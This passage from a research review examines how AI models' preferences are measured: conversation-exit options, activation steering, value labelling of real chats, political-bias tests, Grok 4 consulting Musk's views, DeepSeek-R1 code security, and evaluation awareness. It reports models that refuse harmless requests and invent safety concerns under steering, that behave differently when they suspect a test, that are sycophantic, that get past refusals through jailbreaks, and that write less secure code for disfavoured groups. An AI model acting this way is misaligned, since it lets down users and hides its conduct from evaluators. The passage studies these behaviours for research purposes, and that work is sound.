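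These rates are probably too high. In a separate test, models left more often when another model had written the previous reply, which suggests that the rates could be up to four times too high. The question also produced false exits. For example, if a user had been asking for translations, the model might treat the well-being check as another text to translate. Of the 8,319 cases where Qwen leaned towards leaving WildChat conversations, 1,852 (22%) were this or a similar mistake. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate exit rates of 0.06% to 7%. The correction is rough because the factor of four comes from short artificial prompts, not the conversations themselves.

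### What makes models leave

Most of the known causes of leaving come from the same Qwen cases. As expected, Qwen left when requests were harmful or users were abusive. It also left when a user insisted on being the assistant, asked it to play a role, described something disgusting or expressed pity for it. In some cases it left after a user correctly pointed out an error, and its stated reason was that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. Such explanations may be wrong, like other reasons models give for their behavior.

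The mix of causes also depends on who was using the chatbot. Sexual content accounted for 3,614 of the conversations that ended in an exit, and another 728 were about fish dying from flatulence, probably all from one user. Ensign and colleagues therefore built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single requests that covers 163 kinds of situation more evenly, although 1,460 of the requests are harmful.

They ran many more models on this set, ten times per request and method. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. Individual models differed far more than these medians. On 59 neutral requests, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left 59% of the time when the question listed leaving first and 11% when it listed continuing first. A larger Hermes model with the same post-training data did not often leave on neutral requests.

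Leaving a conversation is distinct from refusing a request. Models left up to 13% of the real conversations without having refused anything, depending on the model and the method. But when a user asked for help covering up a bombing, a model refused and stayed, apparently because it could still try to talk the user out of causing harm.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, separated leaving from refusing most clearly. With some jailbreaks, two Qwen models left without refusing on up to 34% of the BailBench requests, compared with 0% to 2% normally. The models may have left because they were averse to the request and the jailbreak removed only their refusal, or they may have been reacting to the jailbreak itself, since models also leave over jailbreaks.

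### Why the method matters

A preference to leave could survive large differences in the rates. Let P be the probability of leaving a conversation, and suppose that

ln[P / (1 − P)] = k × d + b

where d is how strongly the model is disposed to leave that conversation, and k and b depend on the method. With k = 1 and b = 0, a model would leave a conversation with d = 2 about 88% of the time and one with d = 0 half the time. A method that makes leaving harder, with b = −3, would lower these rates to 27% and 5%. The rates are very different, but the model is still more likely to leave the first conversation. As long as k is positive, no change of method can reverse that order.

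Ensign and colleagues found that which requests prompted a model to leave varied substantially with the method used to offer the option. Changing the wording within a method mostly changed how often the model left, and had little effect on which kinds of request prompted it to leave. They suspected that the position of the offer explained the difference between methods, but moving the text of the question into the system prompt produced a fourth pattern, different from the other three. They regard the problem as unsolved, and point out that people's preferences also change with the wording of a question.

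The comparison with people is fair, but a single leaving rate still doesn't establish a model's disposition to leave, because each method may also measure something else. The question mentions distress before the model has shown any, and naming a welfare team was enough to change several Claude models' answers about their own treatment. A model can also use a tool to avoid answering requests directly, as Qwen did when the researchers gave it a tool that only produced a random word.

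The evidence for a preference is therefore strongest where the methods agree. If a model leaves the same abusive conversation whether it does so by calling a tool, writing a phrase or answering a question, and regardless of the order of the options, the format is unlikely to explain its choice. An exit option that really ended the conversation would add a different kind of evidence, because the model would be carrying out its choice.

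### An exit option in a commercial product

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes an exit option that does end the conversation. The company added it to its consumer chat products mainly as a precaution in case the welfare of models matters. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could, mostly after the users persisted despite repeated refusals.

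Claude's instructions allow it to end a conversation only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. It must not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send further messages in it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

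Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature that lets Claude end conversations. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its writer tried to trigger the feature, but the model kept chatting.

A low rate of use would be weak evidence that Claude is rarely disposed to leave, because its instructions keep it from leaving in nearly every case. When Claude does leave, it is partly obeying a rule about when to do so. According to a prompt that a user published, Microsoft went further with the earlier Bing Chat and instructed it to end any conversation that became tense or confrontational. A model could follow that instruction without having any preference about the conversation.

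### Changing a choice from inside

Gilg and colleagues changed a model's internal activity directly to test whether the model chooses by the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues could read from that activity. The earlier experiments in this section, apart from fine-tuning, changed the text that the model reads.

They first trained a probe to estimate a task's utility from the model's activity x after it has read the task:

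estimated utility = w·x + b

The probe's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the measured utilities of new tasks for Gemma 3 27B, and at 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. They remained accurate for whole topics that the researchers had left out of the probe's training. The probe's weights w define a direction in the model's activity, and activity further along that direction goes with a higher utility.

The researchers then showed Gemma two tasks and changed its activity along this direction, pushing it up while the model processed the words of one task and down for the other. The largest push was 6% of the activity's typical size. At that size, Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when it was pushed down and about 99% of the time when it was pushed up, which is equivalent to moving it from 800 Elo points behind the other task to 800 points ahead. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. The researchers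 chose 6% after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident.

The villain chose whichever task Gilg and colleagues pushed up along the direction, including helpful ones. This suggests that the direction does more than strengthen obedience to a persona. If that were its only effect, any push should have made the villain more likely to choose the harmful task. Across the six characters, the average rate of choosing a task rose from about 5% under the strongest downward push to about 95% under the strongest upward push.

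The direction may still represent something other than preference. Pushing a task's words up along it could make the task more noticeable, and the researchers accept that they have not ruled this out. One way to check would be to ask the model which task it would rather avoid. It should name the pushed-up task less often if the direction represents value, and more often if the direction only makes the task stand out.

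The probe also gives some evidence about what personas do inside a model. Gilg and colleagues wrote replies that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless version of it. The probe's scores were 4.52 points higher for the harmless exchanges with the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones with the villain. This reversal is evidence that the villain persona changes the model's ranking, because we would expect the harmless exchanges to keep scoring higher if the model were only playing a part and its evaluation had not changed. The reversal appeared in Gemma at the end of the model's reply, but not at the end of the user's message, and it did not appear in Qwen at either point.

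A model given conflicting preferences also has to do more than follow instructions. The researchers told a model, for instance, that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt didn't say which preference should take priority. Changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices, at 0.88.

The largest gap in the evidence is that steering had no comparable effect on Qwen's choices to the one it had on Gemma's, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better. Qwen is built differently, so this method of steering may not suit it. Even so, the contrast shows that predicting preferences accurately from internal activity doesn't establish that the activity causes the model's choices. Training can also produce preferences that a probe for the default assistant can't predict well. That probe was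 almost useless for predicting Qwen's choices after the researchers fine-tuned the model to be sadistic.

The test Slama and colleagues proposed would also look for changes in other behaviour. In Gemma, the direction affected more than choices between tasks, including how the model responded to harmful requests. Pushing it one way made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns, while pushing it the other way made the model turn down work as beneath it. These broad effects make it less certain that the direction represents a preference about particular tasks. A closer test would push the direction up at one charity's name in the reading competition and check whether the model then answers more accurately when that charity stands to gain.

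| Lever | Main effect | Most likely explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona with a background only | Answers about harm and fairness vary little, those about authority and purity vary more | Role-play, with no clear change of ranking | Moderate: seven older models, questionnaires only |
| Persona with stated preferences | Reorders choices between tasks | Mostly obedience, with some signs of a changed ranking | Strong for the effect, weaker for the explanation |
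| Instruction to be bold or cautious | Moves risk scores in the stated direction | Obedience | Moderate: six small models |
| Fine-tuning on sample choices | Produces a chosen attitude to risk | Changed ranking | Strong for lotteries, weaker for other risks |
| Exit option | Some models leave some conversations | An existing disposition, mixed with effects of the method | Strong that models leave, weak for any single rate |
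| Restrictive rules for using an exit option | Limit leaving to extreme cases | Suppression and obedience | Weak: based on the design, with no published rates of use |
| Pushing internal activity along a preference direction | Moves choices from about 1% to 99% | Changed ranking while the push lasts | Strong in one model, no comparable effect in another |

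## What records of real use show

Researchers wrote or selected most of the requests in the experiments so far. The companies that run chatbots also have records of what people ask in ordinary use, and how often. Frequency matters because a model that recommends its favourite charity nine times out of ten still influences few people if only one conversation in a million is about choosing a charity.

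Records alone rarely show why a model behaved as it did. If it was less helpful in conversations about one cause, supporters of that cause may have asked for different things than other users did. Usually nobody has measured the model's preferences separately, so there is no ranking to compare with its behaviour.

### Values in Claude's conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), who worked at Anthropic, studied a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The conversations came from about a week in February 2025, and 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model removed the mostly factual ones, such as a check on whether a database query was valid, and kept the 308,210 (44%) that called for judgement, such as whether to change careers.

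To protect privacy, no person read these conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each one and listed the values the assistant's replies expressed, in one to four words per value. A value was any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't match its description and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency". The model listed a user's values only if the user stated them explicitly.

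The model found 3,307 different values in the replies. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

The common labels mostly describe competent service, which is weak evidence of a preference because a helpful reply seldom shows what Claude would have given up to help. How often a label appears also depends on what people ask. If twice as many users wanted help with hacking, "harm prevention" would appear more often even if Claude had not changed.

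To see which values went with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a value and a task occurred together, O, with the number E that they would expect if the two were unrelated:

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are about relationships and 500 express "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, we would expect 5 conversations to have both. If 50 do, r is about 20, far above the threshold of 4.33 that the researchers set to allow for thousands of comparisons.

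In the real data, "healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice, "human agency" with discussions of AI governance, and "historical accuracy" with controversial historical events (r = 24.55). Huang and colleagues treat a larger r as a sign of a stronger link, but r also grows with the amount of data. In a sample ten times as large, the same tenfold excess would give an r of about 64. The figures are therefore better evidence that the links exist than of how strong they are.

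Replies also varied with the user's values. When users said they valued efficiency or authenticity, Claude's replies tended to express the same value. When users valued deception, mostly while trying to obtain harmful or explicit content, the replies tended to express honesty and ethical integrity. A separate prompt sorted the conversations by how far Claude supported the user's values:

| Treatment of the user's values | Share of conversations |
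|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing (accepting the concern but offering another perspective) | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No clear values to respond to | 35.7% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported those values in about 66% of conversations and resisted them in about 8%. Its support doesn't show that it had the same leaning, because it may have been following the user. Claude expressed the same value as the user in about a fifth of the supportive conversations where users stated a value. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was appropriate or sycophantic.

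In records of real use, Claude stated a value openly in 91.4% of the conversations where it strongly resisted the user, compared with 59.2% of those where it strongly supported the user. This suggests that resistance reveals Claude's priorities more clearly. But strong resistance includes every refusal, and it typically involved requests that probably broke Anthropic's usage policy. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests would produce the same record as one with a broader disposition to prevent harm.

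Claude assigned the labels, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's replies. It could also miss a bias that it shares, for instance by labelling a one-sided answer as objective. Six people checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and accepted 98.8% of the labels for Claude's values and 90.0% of those for support or resistance. But accepting a label is easier than arriving at it independently, and the researchers did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another. The reviewers also found it hard to say whose values some replies expressed. For example, a prayer that Claude writes at a user's request expresses "religious devotion", which isn't necessarily one of Claude's own values.

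The mix of requests can affect comparisons between models. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users about three times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but people used Opus more for academic papers and fiction. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remained more "values-laden" even on similar tasks. Their figures for creative writing back this conclusion for how often Opus strongly supported users, but not for how often it strongly resisted them.

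| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all conversations | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong resistance, all conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |

(*The creative writing figures in this column come from the main sample, in which 9% of the conversations were with other Claude models.)

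OpenAI has used conversation records to look for failures instead of values. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to detect from users' responses when a model has done something wrong and to diagnose the problem. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for, but it would probably miss a biased recommendation, because the user would have no reason to complain.

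### Political slant in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) combines a laboratory test with an estimate for real traffic. The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. In the neutral question about the border with Mexico, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded.

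GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

The models gave nearly objective answers to neutral and slightly slanted questions. They showed moderate bias on charged questions, usually by expressing personal opinions, covering one side or amplifying a slant. OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower than their predecessors.

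Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did. This is better evidence of a political leaning than amplification alone, since a model that amplifies any user's slant doesn't favor one side. But the two versions of a question differed in more than their slant. In the liberal question about the border, the user mentions racism and dying children, while in the conservative one the user asks why the military isn't making the border safer. The liberal wording may have been harder to answer neutrally.

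OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of production traffic, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total presumably includes recipes, code and homework, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses concern politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias, and if only 0.1% do, up to 10% could. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

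Outsiders can't check this estimate without access to the traffic, but they can study how people perceive the answers. Harrison (2025) describes one such study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant when models discussed contentious topics. Prompting could make many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the study appeared before GPT-5 and measured the slant readers perceived rather than the faults OpenAI counted.

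Anthropic tests its own and other companies' models with paired prompts, checking whether a model responds differently to two requests on the same topic. These pairs could avoid the problem with OpenAI's unmatched questions, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it is not an independent examiner.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, although the sources a model chooses can determine its answer. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

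The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several users replicated the behaviour and that it also occurred with questions about abortion and immigration. But in one run that Willison describes, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

A forced-choice test would have recorded each of these one-word answers as a stated preference. The copy of Grok's system prompt that Willison obtained did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify Musk as the owner of the company that built it and used his views as a guide to its own. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides, although he had asked for a single word.

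xAI gave a similar explanation. According to the company, Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The main cause therefore seems to have been a guess about whose opinion the user wanted, and not a settled preference between the two sides. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This may stop the searches, but it wouldn't remove a leaning that Grok had already learned in training.

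### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive names

*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses Grok alongside a report that a Chinese model wrote less secure code for groups the Chinese government dislikes. If true, this would be more serious than a biased opinion, because the user might not notice the security flaws.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment on a released model, not a study of records. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied one line of the system prompt, which could mention, for example, an industrial control system based in Tibet. It used 121 versions of this line and sent each task five times per version. Another language model then scored the code for security.

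DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the open weights directly, so no outside filter could have caused these refusals.

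Chance could explain much of the gap between the Tibet figure and the normal rate. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the true rate were 19% for all 121 versions, we would still expect the highest to reach about 25% by chance. The consistent pattern across related names is better evidence than this one result.

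*gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a team's failed attempt to replicate the finding. The team warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they have no background in security. In one experiment, their grader called 85% of the code vulnerable even without sensitive words. An effect that raises the rate from 19% to 27.2% multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 1.6. Starting from 85%, the same proportional increase in odds would raise the rate only to 90%.

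The team also tried a public benchmark that checks code with a program rather than a language model. gersonkroiz reports no noticeable difference between two sensitive phrases and a control across 282 samples. If each condition had 282 samples and the normal rate was near 19%, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and CrowdStrike's difference was 8.2. The failed replication casts doubt on CrowdStrike's finding but doesn't refute it.

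Even if the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training to comply with Chinese rules may have led the model to associate certain names with negative traits, which then affected unrelated work. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in earlier CrowdStrike tests, code for the Islamic State militant group contained nearly twice as many flaws as normal. A model that writes worse code for any group it associates with danger could produce both results without favouring the Chinese government. This would resemble the laboratory finding that models wrote worse for harmful causes, but no better for outcomes they ranked high.

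CrowdStrike did not measure the model's preferences. Researchers could test whether DeepSeek-R1's ranking of the groups predicts how secure the code it writes for each one is. They could include groups that the model ranks low but that have no connection to violence or Chinese politics, which would help distinguish between the explanations.

### The tools that coding assistants install

Developers often let a coding assistant pick the software a project will depend on. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-ended requests such as "add user authentication". They used three Claude models and four starter projects, and no request named a tool. Because the agent could install its choice and build with it, the study comes close to observing choices an agent acts on in ordinary work.

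The agent had strong defaults. When its choice was identifiable, it picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 93.8% of the time and Stripe for payments 91.4% of the time. It mentioned Redux, a well-known library for web applications, 23 times but never chose it as its main recommendation. In 12% of cases it wrote its own solution instead of using an existing product.

Rewording a request affected the agent's choice less than changing the project did. On average, the agent made the same choice across five wordings 76% of the time. For deployment, it always recommended Vercel for the two JavaScript web projects, but it picked Railway 82% of the time for the Python project.

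These defaults count as preferences, but they don't show why the agent makes these choices. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. Some choices fit the existing code, such as FastAPI for a project already built with FastAPI. The agent may also write its own solution because an outside service needs an account that only the user can open. The study shares a weakness with *Values in the Wild*, because Claude Code itself identified the main tool in each response.

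Amplifying, the two researchers' organisation, has since run similar studies. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) adds OpenAI's coding agent and covers 1,470 responses and five projects. In another comparison, Amplifying found that asking the same questions in English and Chinese led to different choices. These studies are not independent replications. Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it now helps makers of developer tools improve how coding agents find and use their products (Amplifying, 2026).

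A better test of preference would give the agent a project for which its usual tool is clearly the worse choice. An agent that picks tools for their quality should switch, while one that keeps its default would be acting on familiarity or on some other disposition that works against the user.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently in tests than in real use because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI states that evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests on current models, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

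A model's awareness that it is being tested could hide a preference or make its effect look smaller. Suppose a model approves requests 10 percentage points more often when they come from people whose cause it favours, but treats everyone equally when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 70% of the trials, researchers will measure a difference of only 3 points. Awareness could also cause the opposite error, because a model that recognises a questionnaire about preferences may give a definite answer that would never affect its work.

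Counting how often models mention a test misses any awareness they don't put into words. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) instead has a judge model read a transcript and answer whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. The benchmark has 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It collects new evaluation transcripts for each model, so the judge sees that model's own behaviour.

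A high score on such a benchmark needs careful interpretation, partly because the mix of formats differs between test and real-use data. The evaluation set has 315 chats and 98 agentic transcripts, while the deployment set has 188 chats and 145 agentic sessions. A judge that labelled every chat an evaluation and every agentic session real use would be right 62% of the time without detecting any signs of a test. The benchmark separates chat and agentic data, so scoring each format on its own removes this shortcut. Even then, a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task.

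### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from records of that use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI had a new model continue recorded production conversations in place of the old model. They counted how often its replies showed various kinds of undesired behaviour and used these counts to forecast its behaviour after release. Unlike traditional tests, the replayed conversations produced rates of evaluation awareness similar to those in production.

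A summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the replay method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among categories of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The paper also reports that the replay method predicted the size of large changes more accurately than the challenging prompts in all 4 categories compared, and more accurately than the rates from the previous production period in 8 of 11. These comparisons cover few categories, and the forecasts concern misbehaviour rather than preferences.

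When researchers replay a recorded conversation with a new model, the earlier replies still come from the old one, and those replies can change what the new model does, as the experiments with exit options showed. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on what a website or program returns, and the record contains only the responses to the old model's actions.

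The same method could supply the controlled comparison that records lack. Researchers could take a real request for help with a fundraising letter and replay it twice, changing only the name of the charity. They could test whether the model's ranking of charities, measured in separate queries, predicts its refusals and the quality of its letters. The original records would show how common such requests are.

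Only the companies have enough private traffic to do this at full scale. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations can help outsiders evaluate models under realistic conditions. The users in public collections may not be typical. In a collection like WildChat, where one person can account for hundreds of conversations, requests about a particular charity could be missing or far more common than in ordinary use.
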